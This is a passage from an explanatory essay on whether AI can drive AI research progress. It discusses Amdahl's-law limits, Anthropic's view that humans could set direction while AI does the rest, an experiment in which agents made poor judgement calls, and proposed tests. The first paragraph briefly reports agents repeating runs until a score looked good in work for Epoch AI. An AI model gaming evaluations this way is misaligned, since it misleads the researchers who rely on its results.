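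Only the companies that build the largest models can carry this out, and they have reasons to keep the answer secret. A series can also mislead because two runs of the same recipe give slightly different models, so a small benefit may be chance. Agents that can see the scores may also repeat runs until one looks good, as they did for Epoch AI. Whoever runs the final comparison should therefore fix the number of runs beforehand and use tests that the agents have never seen.

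### Is judgement the bottleneck?

Most of the evidence so far shows AI doing well at tasks it is given and badly at deciding what is worth doing. Whether that weakness matters depends on how AI progress happens.

Anthropic argues that Claude's ability to choose problems well matters less than people think. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make a model larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at this kind of work. Even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, people could set the direction, which Anthropic says is a "single-digit fraction" of the work, and leave the rest to AI.

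Amdahl's law limits how much this arrangement can speed up research. If setting the direction takes 5% of the work and people do it no faster than before, research can become at most 20 times as fast. That would be an enormous change, but the speedup would level off instead of compounding. If direction takes 30% of the work, the limit is 3.3 times. Anthropic has already run into such bottlenecks. Its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and they have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue, so choosing among them takes more of their attention.

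A different objection, from the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, is that judgement may not be a separate part of the work. Their agents started with reasonable hypotheses and had the skill to test them, but failed later, when they had to decide whether a dataset was good enough, whether a bad result meant the idea was wrong, and when to start again. Researchers face such decisions every day. If people have to make all of them, the share of work left to people is well above 5%. If agents make them badly, faster execution produces more unreliable experiments.

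But Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. A company that wants its next model to write better code can measure that directly and have agents try thousands of changes. Its researchers need a score that keeps rising and still reflects how well the model codes, but they don't need an original question. METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI, suggests that a lot of progress can come from such work. The estimate is weaker evidence about abilities that are hard to measure, and that difficulty may be slowing their improvement.

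Judgement may also improve. Companies have trained models to code and do mathematics by rewarding answers that a program can check, but nobody has an equally reliable check for a good research question. AI reviewers could perhaps supply one. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, though they mixed the fatal flaws in with minor ones. Both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether these reviewers recognise good research or reject almost everything. Testing them on a mix of strong and weak unpublished papers, already graded by experts, would show which quite cheaply.

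An AI company could test Anthropic's argument on the models it has already built. It could list the changes that made one generation better than the last and measure how much each contributed. Researchers who hadn't seen the measurements would then sort the changes into routine fixes and new ideas. If routine fixes account for 90% of the gain, AI can drive most progress with the abilities it already has. If a few new ideas account for half of it, the pace of progress will depend on who comes up with the next such idea.
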